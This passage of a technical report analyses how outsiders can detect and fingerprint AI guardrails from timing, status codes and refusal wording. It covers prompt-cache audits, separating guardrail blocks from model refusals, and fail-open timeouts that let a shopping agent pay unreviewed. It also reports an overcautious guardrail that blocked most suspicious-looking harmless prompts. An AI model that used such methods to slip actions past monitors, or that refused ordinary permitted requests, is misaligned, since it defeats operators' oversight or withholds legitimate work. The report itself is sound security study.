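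Medians don't help if most requests are slow. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) describes tests of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. In one condition, vLLM answered most requests quickly and a minority slowly, so the median reflected a normal fast response. In another, with prompts of 8,192 tokens, the server was saturated, so the median wait of 63.3 seconds for the first token mostly measured time spent in the queue.

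The response times are also unlikely to be independent, because a server that is busy now will probably still be busy a second later. If each time has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the outsider sends all of one group before the other, the outsider needs about three times as many requests, or roughly 750 per group instead of 251.

Ignoring correlation between measurements can produce false alarms. An earlier statistical tool had reported a timing leak in mbedTLS, an encryption library, but researchers could not find the leak in the code. In *SILENT*, Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) reexamined the measurements and found that they were strongly correlated. Their own test, which allows for this correlation, found no leak.

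They also checked how well an outsider can predict the sample size needed. They built a web server that took slightly longer to reject a login if the username existed, then used an initial 10,000 measurements to estimate how many were needed to detect the difference. On a local network, the estimate was 1,061 and the actual number was about 1,200. For one connection over the internet, the estimate was 1,846, but the test needed about 7,000. For a connection between continents, the data were too noisy to give an estimate. A calculated sample size is best treated as a minimum.

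### How much a single request reveals

The same two cases look quite different if the outsider has only one request to judge. Suppose two kinds of request are equally likely, and the outsider already knows the average time for each. The best rule is to guess according to which side of the midpoint the time falls on. The guess is right with probability:

p = Φ(Δ/2σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and a guess that is right with probability p provides:

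1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Difference and standard deviation | Guess is right | Information per guess | Requests per group to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms and 200 ms | 55% | 0.007 bits | 251 |
| 1 s and 0.5 s | 84% | 0.37 bits | 4 |

A guess that is right 55% of the time is hardly better than a coin toss, so the outsider can easily establish a difference across hundreds of requests and still learn almost nothing about any one of them. Recording the time itself raises the information somewhat, to about 0.011 and 0.49 bits, because a time far from the midpoint is stronger evidence than one close to it.

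Repeating the same prompt also helps. To be right 95% of the time, the outsider would have to average about 174 timings in the first case and 3 in the second. When Song and colleagues tested whether a cache held an answer to a similar question, their accuracy rose from 81.4% with one trial to 95.4% with five.

All these figures assume the outsider knows both averages, which are hard to estimate without labeled examples. Caching may also make a repeated prompt faster. If one kind of request is much more common than the other, each timing provides less information, because there was less uncertainty to begin with.

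### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't assume that the data are normally distributed. For every possible time, it compares the share of each group that had finished by then. If 60% of one group had finished within 400 ms but only 35% of the other, the gap at that time is 25 percentage points. The test takes the largest gap and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Because it compares the whole distributions, the test can detect a change in the spread of response times even when the averages match.

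In the two worked cases, the largest gaps would be about 10 and 68 points. With 250 timings per group, a gap in the expected direction must be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level, and about 27 points at a stricter threshold of 10⁻⁸. An observed gap of 10 points would need about 1,860 timings per group to meet the stricter threshold.

Strict thresholds are useful because outsiders rarely run just one test. If someone tests 20 kinds of prompt at the 5% level and there are no real differences, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a threshold of 0.25%. This nearly doubles the sample needed for the 50 ms case, from 251 to about 478 per group.

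Even after a correction for multiple tests, a large enough sample makes trivial differences statistically significant. Dunsche and colleagues therefore have the user choose a difference too small to matter, and test whether the real difference is larger. In a study of a filter, that limit should be at least as large as the differences between prompts that have causes other than the filter.

### Audits of prompt caching

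Tests like these work over the internet. In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues ran tests from California on 17 commercial providers to find out which cached prompts and whether customers shared a cache. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which were very unlikely to be in any cache. To produce a cache hit, one account sent a prompt between 1 and 25 times, and then the same or another account sent one that began the same way. To produce a miss, they sent a new random prompt.

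To remove sources of bias, Gu and colleagues limited each answer to one token, so response length could not vary, and collected 250 timings of each type in random order. They applied a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a threshold of 10⁻⁸, which they lowered further when they ran several tests. One test used up to about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 for the chat models.

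The researchers detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and 7 of those shared a cache between customers. Many p-values were far below the significance threshold. For GPT-4o mini, a test with identical prompts gave a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶⁶ using the client's own timings and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ using processing times that the server included in its responses. More than half of the services returned such times, which avoid most of the network noise.

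Single requests were harder to classify. Gu and colleagues measured how well individual timings identified cache hits using average precision, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance for groups of equal size. With client-side timings, average precision ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, but it fell to chance as the prompts got shorter because caching saved less work. The researchers also tried to detect a single additional cached token, which would have helped them reconstruct other people's prompts, but could not do it reliably.

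Anthropic and OpenAI had stated that customers in the same organization shared a cache for the chat models tested, and the audits' timings were consistent with this. DeepSeek also cached prompts, and its responses reported how many tokens came from the cache, but the test found no difference in timing (p = 0.75). A negative result therefore does not prove that a hidden component is absent.

In a later audit, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in late 2025, directly and through the gateway OpenRouter, with 250 interleaved pairs of requests in each condition. In one test of the provider Fireworks, cache hits averaged 386 ms and misses 428 ms, a difference of only 42 ms but a statistically significant one (p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵). A test of the provider Groq also found a significant difference, but hits were slower on average than misses (0.77 seconds against 0.46). Usage data confirmed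 that caching worked, so someone with only the timings could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of services that relay requests to AI providers, avoids network noise by relying mainly on the reported number of cached tokens.

Gu and colleagues also used timing to infer the architecture of text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI had not published. They found cache hits for prompts that began the same way but ended differently, which is possible only if the model processes each token without looking at later ones. Assuming the model is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, it must be decoder-only.

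That inference worked because only one type of Transformer could explain the result, whereas a delayed rejection usually has more than one possible explanation. The auditors could also create a cache hit or miss at will, using random prompts that were otherwise alike. An outside tester usually can't switch a guardrail off and resend the same prompt, so even an extremely small p-value may show only that two prompts take different amounts of time.

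## Telling a guardrail block from the model's own refusal

An outsider who gets a one-line apology after a second can't easily tell whether the model or a guardrail produced it. Two prompts often take different amounts of time because the model refused one of them, and a short refusal can look like a guardrail ending the request early. The wording may not help either, because a guardrail can return the same sentence the model would have written.

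### The same sentence from two sources

Some models' own refusals are so uniform that they look like canned messages. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study that classifies language models' refusals, found 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no explanation, 72% of which read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama-3.1-8B also had one dominant form. Newer models varied their wording more and tended to give reasons, so repeated identical refusals from a newer model are better evidence of a guardrail.

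Operators can also make a guardrail block look like the model's own refusal. AWS Bedrock lets customers choose the message that a guardrail returns when it blocks a prompt, so a customer could copy the model's usual wording.

Other services label their blocks. The business-software company Infor gives an example reply in its guide *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*. The reply contains a stock sentence, a field showing that the guardrail intervened, the category of violation and a count of zero tokens used. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the Claude API returns the stop reason "refusal" when its streaming classifiers intervene, although people also use that word for the model's own decision not to answer.

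A block can also arrive as an error in HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests. Each HTTP reply has a status code, such as 200 for success or 400 for a bad request. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, the developer dw-eastwind (2026) reported that a routine search for industrial safety products had returned a 400 with a content-filter code. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), language models were given long lists of encyclopedia entries, and two of six providers rejected some of the requests with error messages about potentially unsafe or high-risk content.

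The API returns these labels to the developer, whose application may pass them on to users or replace them with its own message. Users of two applications with the same guardrail can therefore see very different amounts of evidence.

Inconsistent verdicts don't show whether a filter or the model refused, because both can vary. In the encyclopedia study, the provider Moonshot blocked ten identical requests in a row after passing two earlier ones with the same prompt. The changing verdicts that Villa and colleagues saw in DALL·E 3 could therefore have come from either a filter or the model that rewrote the prompts.

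### Why total response time misleads

Suppose network and queueing delays add 0.2 seconds to each request to a service. Its model takes 0.4 seconds to read a prompt and then writes one token every 20 ms. A 300-token answer takes 6.6 seconds and a 10-token refusal takes 0.8 seconds. Harmful prompts that the model refuses therefore get a response in about an eighth of the time a full answer takes, even though the service has no guardrail.

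The table compares these two responses with blocks by a guardrail that checks the prompt first and returns a canned message as long as the refusal.

| Response | First text arrives | Response complete | Total time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's 300-token answer, no guardrail | 0.62 s | 6.60 s | 22 ms |
| Model's 10-token refusal, no guardrail | 0.62 s | 0.80 s | 80 ms |
| 10-token block after a 0.1-second check | 0.30 s | 0.30 s | 30 ms |
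| 10-token block after a 0.6-second check | 0.80 s | 0.80 s | 80 ms |

The refusal and the slower block take exactly the same time. An outsider can identify the faster block by its time per token, because this model can't produce a ten-token reply at 30 ms per token. But the outsider has to compare the block with other short replies. The long answer took only 22 ms per token because the fixed delay of 0.6 seconds was spread over 300 tokens instead of ten, so even the fast block looks slow next to it.

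If the service streams its replies, the time to the first token can distinguish the refusal from the slower block. The refusal starts after 0.62 seconds and streams over the next 0.18 seconds, while the block's canned message arrives all at once after 0.80 seconds. A gateway that releases text in batches, as Redpanda's does, would remove this difference because a ten-token refusal would also arrive all at once.

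A guardrail also delays the model's own refusals. With the 0.6-second check in place, the model's refusal would take 1.4 seconds and a block would still take 0.8. The outsider might then see two clusters of short replies, but two guardrails running in sequence could produce the same pattern.

Some blocks are much slower than a short refusal. If an output filter in the invented service blocked a 300-token answer, the canned message could take almost seven seconds to arrive, far longer than a ten-token refusal from that model would take. But a model that does hidden reasoning before replying could take just as long to refuse.

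### An experiment with 162 configurations

Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, tested whether someone with black-box access can tell guardrail blocks from the model's own refusals without knowing anything about the model or the guardrail. Their method compares a service's responses to harmless and malicious prompts, using HTTP signals (status codes, headers and the structure of the reply), wording (explicit blocking language and repeated templates), and timing (total response time and estimated time per generated token).

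The outsider tests whether each signal differs between the two groups, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous measurements such as times. The direction of the difference also matters, since a drop in total time may point to a block. The signals that differ form a fingerprint of how that service blocks requests, and the outsider can compare later refusals with it.

Researchers at Lancaster University and Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, combined nine guardrails, six styles of returning a block and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) into 162 configurations. Each run used 40 prompts. Mindgard's own account, *Behind the Refusal* (2026), describes the test systems.

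The method detected the guardrail in every configuration and raised no false alarm on the unguarded control. HTTP signals alone detected it in only 67% of configurations, because some blocking styles don't visibly change the HTTP part of the reply. One would expect this share if four of the six styles always changed that part and the other two never did.

The researchers also had a language model judge the text of the replies. It detected 86% of the guardrails, but also reported a guardrail in 33% of the controls that had none. Such false positives are easy to make when a model's own refusals sound canned, as GPT-4o's often did.

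The false-alarm figures may rest on very few cases. Only three models could be tested without a guardrail, so if the researchers ran one control for each, the judge's 33% false-alarm rate was a single mistake. Zero false alarms in three tries would also be weak evidence for the full method, because a method with a 60% false-alarm rate would still produce none in three tries about 6% of the time.

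Detecting that a service has a guardrail is easier than telling whether the guardrail produced a particular refusal. Hackett and Garraghan tested their fingerprints on the harder task, using 100 prompts that the method had not used before, and reached an average F1 score of 98%. Separation was perfect for five of the nine guardrails. If the average is over all nine, the other four averaged about 95.5%.

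The method also infers which kinds of content a guardrail blocks, and the results broadly matched the vendors' descriptions. One classifier described as detecting prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions) also gave a weak signal for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). The two categories overlap, which may explain the signal more than any feature of the classifier does.

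HTTP and wording signals were the most reliable. Timing helped, but Mindgard says it could also cause false alarms, because an unguarded model sometimes writes shorter responses to malicious prompts. The invented service above has the same problem. The 98% therefore doesn't measure how well timing works alone. Where a provider gives blocks and refusals the same status code, headers and wording, an outsider has to rely mostly on timing, the weakest of the three kinds of signal.

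### From test systems to live services

Hackett and Garraghan could score their method because they had built the systems and knew which component had produced each refusal. Villa and colleagues didn't have that information because they studied a live service. Nobody appears to have published a test on a commercial service that the researchers did not set up, with reliable labels showing which refusals were guardrail blocks.

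The number of configurations also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because the same nine guardrails appear in 18 configurations each, returning their verdicts in six different styles. The results are convincing evidence that the method can handle those six styles. They are weaker evidence that it can handle a new guardrail, or a new style in which a provider has deliberately copied the model's refusals.

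Many live services also have more than one guardrail. An application may run its own while the model's supplier runs another, and a fingerprint could mix the two. A method that looks for blocks also misses cases where a guardrail repairs an answer instead. In one set-up in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), which compares places to put a filter, the service rewrites a flagged response once and blocks it only if the filter flags it again.

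The reliability of a fingerprint's block labels also depends on what share of refusals are blocks. Suppose a fingerprint correctly labels 98% of guardrail blocks and 98% of the model's own refusals. If half of all refusals are blocks, 98% of its block labels will be correct. If only one in twenty is a block, the figure drops to 72%, because there are now 19 model refusals for every block, and 2% of those are mislabeled as blocks. An outsider usually doesn't know the share in advance.

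Guardrail blocks could be easier to identify on a live service than on these test systems. Newer models' refusals are more varied, so a repeated template should stand out, and many providers label their blocks. Still, a perfect score on the test systems may not carry over to a live service, especially if the provider is trying to make blocks look like refusals. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers guardrail detection as a feature of its testing tool.

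### Recognizing a known guardrail

*Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AP-Test, which checks whether a service uses a particular open-source guardrail by sending prompts that this guardrail wrongly blocks and others allow. Yang and colleagues tested it for four candidates: WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard. For each of two language models, they built one system with no guardrail and ten with different guardrails, and AP-Test classified them all correctly. It also correctly classified 36 systems that combined various guardrails before and after the model. It responded to two guardrails that other developers had made by retraining LlamaGuard, so a match may identify a family of products rather than an exact product. AP-Test relies only on whether the system refuses, not on timing. But the tester needs a copy of the candidate guardrail to prepare the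 prompts, and Yang and colleagues did not test rule-based filters or secret, proprietary guardrails, which they consider a harder problem.

### The operator's exact count

The operator of a service can tell blocks from refusals without fingerprints, because the operator knows what text the guardrail returns. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied guardrails that check a prompt and, if they block it, return a fixed sentence without calling the model. A blocked prompt therefore can't also produce a model refusal, and the operator can count blocks by matching the fixed sentence exactly. Zhang and colleagues avoided looser matching because it would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks, a mistake outsiders always risk making.

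They then used a language-model judge to count refusals among the prompts that the guardrail had allowed, and calculated:

guardrail's share = blocks / (blocks + model refusals)

The main comparison put WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two open-weight models that accept both text and images. Each test had 100 harmful prompts. In some tests, the prompts were encoded, meaning rewritten to hide the plain request.

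| What the guardrail received | Blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the cases in the first two rows can occur in a running service. In the third, the test harness gave the guardrail a plain version of the request that no real attacker would have supplied. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the reference code for such tests, which stores only one version of each prompt and so has no separate record of what the attacker sent and what the benchmark recorded. All three rows would look identical in a results table that listed only the guardrail, the models and the prompts.

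The researchers had chosen this analysis after collecting the first data, so they registered their predictions and tested them on 20 new sets of results. The predictions held, and a second collection gave nearly the same counts.

The operator's count covers guardrails that block a request, but not defenses that change the prompt and pass it on. If the model supplier also runs a filter, the count doesn't separate that filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. In one kind of test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's API filter returned empty responses to 82–93% of prompts, whichever defense the researchers had added. Their judge counted these as refusals, so they left those results out of one of their analyses. For the comparison in the table, they used models that they ran themselves, which ruled out a supplier's filter.

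### Refusals do not measure a guardrail's contribution

Two systems in the same study refused harmful requests almost equally often, but for different reasons. Both used the model InternVL3-8B and received the requests as images. With a guardrail that could read images, the system refused 100 of 100 requests, and the guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. With a text-only guardrail, it refused 91 of 100, and the guardrail produced none. Someone counting refusals from outside would probably conclude that both guardrails worked well.

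That mistake could be serious if the operator changed the model. Pixtral-12B answered the same requests much more often. With no guardrail, 60% of the attacks using images succeeded against it. With two text-only guardrails, the figures were 59% and 61%, while the guardrail that read images reduced it to 2%. The text-only guardrails were equally ineffective in front of both models, but InternVL3-8B's own refusals had hidden this.

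Even the guardrail's exact share of refusals doesn't show how much harm it prevents, because the model would have refused some of the blocked requests itself or given a harmless answer. When WildGuard received the encoded requests, it produced 41–45% of the refusals, but attacks succeeded only 9 to 20 percentage points less often than with no guardrail. The smallest of the four reductions was not statistically significant.

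Measuring a guardrail's contribution requires running the same prompts with and without it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) does this with Jev, a model that scores prompts for risk. It compares a language model with no filter, with a single prompt check, and with a prompt check plus checks on some of the answers, on the grounds that a filter's accuracy at classifying prompts doesn't establish how it changes the whole system. Outside testers usually can't make this comparison because they can't switch the guardrail off.

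The comparison also has to include harmless requests, because a system that refused everything would stop every attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless text prompts and 78 of 100 harmless prompts chosen because they look suspicious. An outsider who tested the service mainly with suspicious-looking prompts would see many refusals and could easily mistake an overcautious guardrail for an accurate one.

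## Timeouts and the rule for a missing verdict

If the guardrail takes too long to reach a verdict, the service stops waiting and applies a preset rule. A fail-open service lets the request through, while a fail-closed one blocks it. An outsider who recognizes such a timeout may learn how long the service waits and which rule it follows.

### Why operators set limits

A reasoning guardrail's running time varies because the length of its analysis depends on the content. Zhou and colleagues timed several such guardrails on ordinary content. WebGuard, which checks the actions of web-browsing agents, took 1.28 seconds per action. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose main model rates the risk of each action when proposing it, took about 9.2 seconds. ShieldAgent, which checks every action of a desktop agent in three ways, took 12.4 seconds.

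The longest single check in the same experiments took 730.8 seconds, or more than 12 minutes. Delays also add up over a task. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the checks on a coding task, which take 138 seconds in total under normal conditions, could take more than 59 minutes. Few users would wait that long, and the provider would pay for the computation.

Operators can set the limit in seconds or in tokens. A limit in seconds can cover the whole wait, including time in a queue. A token limit counts only the guardrail's output, so it caps the compute used for each check but doesn't prevent a long wait on a busy server.

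A guardrail that runs out of tokens may have written pages of analysis but no verdict. The program that reads its output then determines what happens, even if nobody deliberately chose a rule for this case. ShieldAgent's program looks for "safe" or "unsafe" and treats a missing answer as unsafe, so it blocks the action. In a test with several cooperating agents, another guardrail used up its budget, and the system passed on malicious content that the guardrail would normally have blocked.

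### What an outsider sees at the limit

Suppose a guardrail normally needs 1 to 5 seconds, the service stops waiting after 30, and everything else takes 2 seconds.

| What happened | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail allowed the action | 3 to 7 s | The action completes |
| The guardrail blocked the action | 3 to 7 s | The action does not happen |
| Timeout, fail-open | About 32 s | The action completes |
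| Timeout, fail-closed | About 32 s | The action does not happen |

A 30-second limit cuts off checks that might otherwise take 35, 60 or 200 seconds, depending on the content, so their response times cluster near 32 seconds. A single 32-second response is weak evidence of a timeout, because a verdict can arrive just before the limit. Ten response times near 32 seconds that differ by only a fraction of a second are much stronger evidence.

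If actions usually complete after this delay, the service probably fails open; otherwise, it probably fails closed. But the delay alone doesn't show which component timed out. Tools, databases and gateways also have time limits, often at round numbers such as 30 or 60 seconds. A failure after a steady delay could come from a broken tool, and a success could follow a timeout in a step the agent didn't need, such as an optional search.

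Retries make the limit harder to work out. If the service calls the guardrail three times before giving up, the steady delay becomes 92 seconds, and an outsider could easily conclude that the limit is 90. An agent may also respond to a block by trying another route and hit another timeout, so a whole task can take several times the limit.

Fail-closed timeouts are usually easier to notice than fail-open ones because something visibly goes wrong. The security company NeuralTrust publishes code that connects its guardrail, TrustGuard, to other software. If this code can't reach TrustGuard and the operator has chosen to fail closed, it returns a 503 error with the message "TrustGuard unavailable". If the operator has chosen to fail open, it logs a warning for the operator and the request continues as normal. After a fail-open timeout, the delay may be the only evidence an outsider gets.

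### Timeouts under ordinary load

A guardrail can also be slow on unremarkable content because the server is busy. *Persona Guardrail*, which describes a system that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents, measures this effect. The guardrail writes a single token, allow or block, so its running time depends very little on how hard the content is to judge.

As the load rose from 5 to 50 requests per second, the median time stayed between 19 and 25 ms and the 90th percentile between 57 and 61 ms. The 99th percentile, which the slowest 1% of calls exceed, rose from 77 to 104 ms and passed 100 ms at 30 requests per second. These figures are for one accelerator, the chip that runs the model, and exclude network and application delays. The slow calls appeared while the accelerator's utilization was still below 65%.

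The guardrail therefore met Uber's 90th-percentile target of 100 ms at every load tested. The paper doesn't describe a cutoff at 100 ms, but if there were one, about 1% of calls would time out at 30 requests per second, or roughly 18 a minute. If timeouts are independent, an agent task with forty checks would have a 33% chance of at least one, and a fail-closed rule would interrupt about a third of such tasks even if every action in them was harmless.

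Real timeouts are usually much longer than 100 ms, so a guardrail this fast should rarely reach them. A reasoning guardrail on a busy commercial service could time out more often, because response times there vary far more.

Retrying can help distinguish the two causes. The second try will probably succeed if the request timed out during a brief busy period, but will probably time out again if the content makes the guardrail write too much.

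Some requests get no verdict even though nothing timed out. Uber's system rejects prompts that exceed a length cap, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before the guardrail model runs. An outsider who saw long prompts fail quickly might wrongly conclude that a keyword filter had blocked them.

### Failure rules in current products

Vendors have chosen different defaults. In the documentation for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects applications to AI models and guardrails, *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a product that fails open, while *PANW Prisma AIRS* and *Vigil Guard* describe products that fail closed. LiteLLM also lists fail-closed as the default for PromptGuard. Fiddler, a company that monitors AI systems, uses both rules. Mend's *error handling* covers a software library that adds guardrails to model calls.

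| Guardrail | Default rule as of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan Cygnal | Fail-open, with a 30-second limit |
| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | Fail-closed, with a 10-second limit |
| Vigil Guard | Fail-closed if the guardrail is unreachable |
| PromptGuard | Fail-closed if the guardrail is unreachable |
| Fiddler | Fail-closed if the guardrail is unreachable, fail-open if one of its internal checks times out or fails |
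| Mend | Fail-open if a guardrail fails to run |

Customers can change these settings, so an outsider can't tell which rule a service follows just from knowing the product. One observation may not be enough either. Under Fiddler's defaults, an outsider who saw requests fail during an outage would wrongly predict that they would also fail when a check was merely slow.

TrustGuard uses one setting for connection errors, timeouts and every reply other than a normal success. Those replies include ones that reject the customer's credentials or report too many requests, according to NeuralTrust. With fail-open turned on, an expired key could disable all inspection. Such rejections usually arrive quickly, so users might not notice a delay. Palo Alto's integration always blocks requests on configuration errors, even if the customer has chosen to allow them when the guardrail is unavailable.

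According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the coding agent Claude Code denies an action if its classifier gives no verdict, either because a separate safety check refused the classifier's request or because the software could not parse the response. A timeout would presumably have the same result. Users may not need to infer this from timing, since Anthropic lists an error message that Claude Code "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety".

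Claude Code is more permissive when a subagent, a helper that works on part of a task, returns its results. The classifier checks each action the subagent takes, then reviews the full history when the subagent finishes. If a separate safety check blocks that final review, Claude Code still returns the results, with a warning to treat them as untrusted.

When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wants to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment where it can work freely, a second agent reviews the action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. The document doesn't state whether a timed-out action runs, but presumably it doesn't, because these actions need approval. After a denial, Codex tells the main agent not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. After a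 timeout, the agent could reasonably ask again, and if the second request were approved, an outsider might see only a long delay followed by success.

### Ten shopping tasks with a slowed guardrail

Zhou and colleagues tested both rules on a shopping site they built for the purpose. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini attempted ten tasks, such as searching for products and checking out, while WebGuard judged each action. In three of the four conditions, untrusted content on the site slowed the guardrail.

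| Condition | Tasks completed | Mean time per step | Tokens per task | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s | 793 | 0 |
| Slowed, no limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s | 31,203 | 5 |
| Slowed, 30-second limit, then allow | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s | 2,409 | 17 |
| Slowed, 30-second limit, then block | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s | 5,644 | 34 |

The slowdown is clear, but with ten tasks per condition, none of the differences in task success is statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the allow rule did better than the baseline because timeouts bypassed the guardrail's mistaken blocks. That is possible, but the difference is one task and could easily be chance.

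The checkout task is better evidence of what failing open can do. Ten of the agent's 11 steps timed out, and it entered payment details and placed the order without review. Under the block rule, the system blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions across all tasks.

The guardrail's average of 57.51 seconds per step should be impossible if a check can last at most 30 seconds, but automatic retries could account for it. If the system tried each timed-out check three times, the 34 timeouts would take 90 seconds each and contribute 55.6 seconds to the average over 55 steps. However, the paper doesn't mention retries, and the average may include other delays.

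The condition with no limit also had five timeouts. Some other part of the system may have had its own limit, in which case the 35.28-second average understates how long the guardrail would have run. The paper doesn't explain what happened to those five actions.

The checkout task also had a large effect on the averages. With no limit, it used 168,045 tokens, more than half the total for all ten tasks. It took 1,310.8 seconds over 15 steps, or about 87 seconds per step. The paper's figures show that this was the total time for the task, though the paper presents it as a single guardrail call lasting 21 minutes.

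The 30-second limit appears to have saved a lot of computation, since tokens per task fell from 31,203 to 2,409 under the allow rule. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the count includes checks that timed out, and the guardrail may keep generating tokens after the service stops waiting.

### How a shared guardrail spreads delay

Many agents or customers may share one guardrail. If it handles requests one at a time, a slow check delays every request behind it, a problem called head-of-line blocking. Zhou and colleagues measured this in LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems. A supervising agent assigned tasks to four workers, whose messages went through the same guardrail in turn. One worker's content occupied the guardrail for more than 12 minutes. The system's throughput fell by 23.3%, and the workers with harmless tasks waited 113 to 146 seconds.

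A time limit protects the other users only if it also stops the slow check. Suppose a check would take two minutes and the service waits at most 30 seconds for a verdict. If the service cancels the check at the limit, the guardrail can start the next one after 30 seconds. If the check keeps running, every request that arrives in its first 90 seconds will time out before the guardrail has read it. Those users' actions will then go ahead unchecked under a fail-open rule or fail under a fail-closed one.

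When users share a guardrail, an outsider's request can therefore time out because of something another user sent. Ten timeouts in a row may all have the same cause, so they are much weaker evidence about the outsider's own requests than ten timeouts spread over several days.

### Alternatives to one fixed rule

Zhou and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit any fixed timeout, either getting unreviewed actions through if the operator allows actions without a verdict, or causing a denial of service if the operator blocks them. They considered filtering the incoming content, capping the number of tokens and using a more capable guardrail model, but none of these defenses solved the problem.

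The argument is convincing for a system that applies the same rule to every action and has no other fallback. Operators have other options, but the study did not test them together with a timeout.

The simplest change is a shorter time limit. The 30-second limit was more than 20 times WebGuard's normal time per step. With a 5-second limit, for example, ten timeouts would add 50 seconds to a task instead of five minutes. But a shorter limit would cut off more checks that were slow for ordinary reasons, and under a fail-open rule the actions being checked would go ahead unreviewed.

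The slowdown also depends on the model. The same content made checks take 27.6 times as long with GPT-4o-mini, 6.9 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 2.8 times with Qwen3.5-9B. In this comparison DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, slowed much less than GPT-4o-mini, which isn't one, although Zhou and colleagues argue that stronger reasoning models are more vulnerable.

Operators can avoid most of the problem by using a guardrail that gives very short verdicts. Uber's guardrail outputs one token, so hostile content can't make its answer longer, and the cap on prompt length limits its input. ShieldAgent's developers trained it to be brief, and it normally stopped after about 170 tokens per check. Zhou and colleagues got much longer outputs by forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point, which someone who can only place text on a web page normally couldn't do.

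A short verdict leaves less room to reason about complicated cases. Uber's guardrail caught 97% of attacks on its developers' own benchmark, but it checks only the user's message and the agent's final response, not the actions in between. The guardrail in *Protect* outputs its verdict before its explanation, so cutting it off would lose only the explanation, but the explanation can't inform the verdict.

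A cascade, such as Anthropic's check of agent actions, also limits how often the slow stage runs. If that stage failed closed, it would block only actions that the quick first check had already flagged.

Separate queues can stop one customer's slow checks from delaying everyone else. In *Red Hat puts AI on a tighter leash*, Russo describes software for running AI models that shares computing capacity fairly between customers and gives urgent requests priority. This doesn't help a customer whose own content is slow to check. It may also make the guardrail easier to study from outside, since an outsider's timeouts would more often result from their own requests.

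The system can also ask a person. Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

But people can't replace the guardrail for long. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from Codex's use inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven, and only three cases ended with a question to the user. If every review had timed out and gone to a person, the user would have faced 720 questions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve commands they don't fully understand, so someone who can cause many timeouts may also get careless approvals. The system also needs a rule for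 when nobody is available to answer.

That rule can depend on the stakes. Letting an agent open a product page without a verdict usually risks little, while a payment may be hard to reverse. Claude Code treats actions differently according to risk. Most file reads, and most edits in the user's working folder, skip the classifier, so a slow classifier can't delay them. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes rules that apply before the classifier runs and either forbid an action or require the user's approval. A similar rule for payments would have stopped the shopping agent from placing its order unreviewed, however many checks had timed out.

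Someone who could cause timeouts could still prevent purchases on such a system, so Zhou and colleagues are right that a time limit always has a drawback. But a delayed purchase is usually much less harmful than an unauthorized payment, and the operator can choose which to risk. Rules that depend on the stakes are also harder to infer from outside, because someone who tested only harmless actions might see them all go ahead after a timeout and wrongly conclude that a payment would too.

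## What outcomes and timing are worth to an adaptive adversary

An adaptive adversary uses the response to one attempt to choose the next. Someone who can try often enough can make progress from very weak signals, so the danger depends on how much they learn from each attempt and how many attempts they can make.

### At most one bit per attempt

An outsider sees an agent's task either succeed or fail. The outcome provides at most one bit of information, and it provides a full bit only if the outsider thought success and failure were equally likely beforehand. If the outsider expected a 90% chance of success, the outcome provides 0.47 bits on average.

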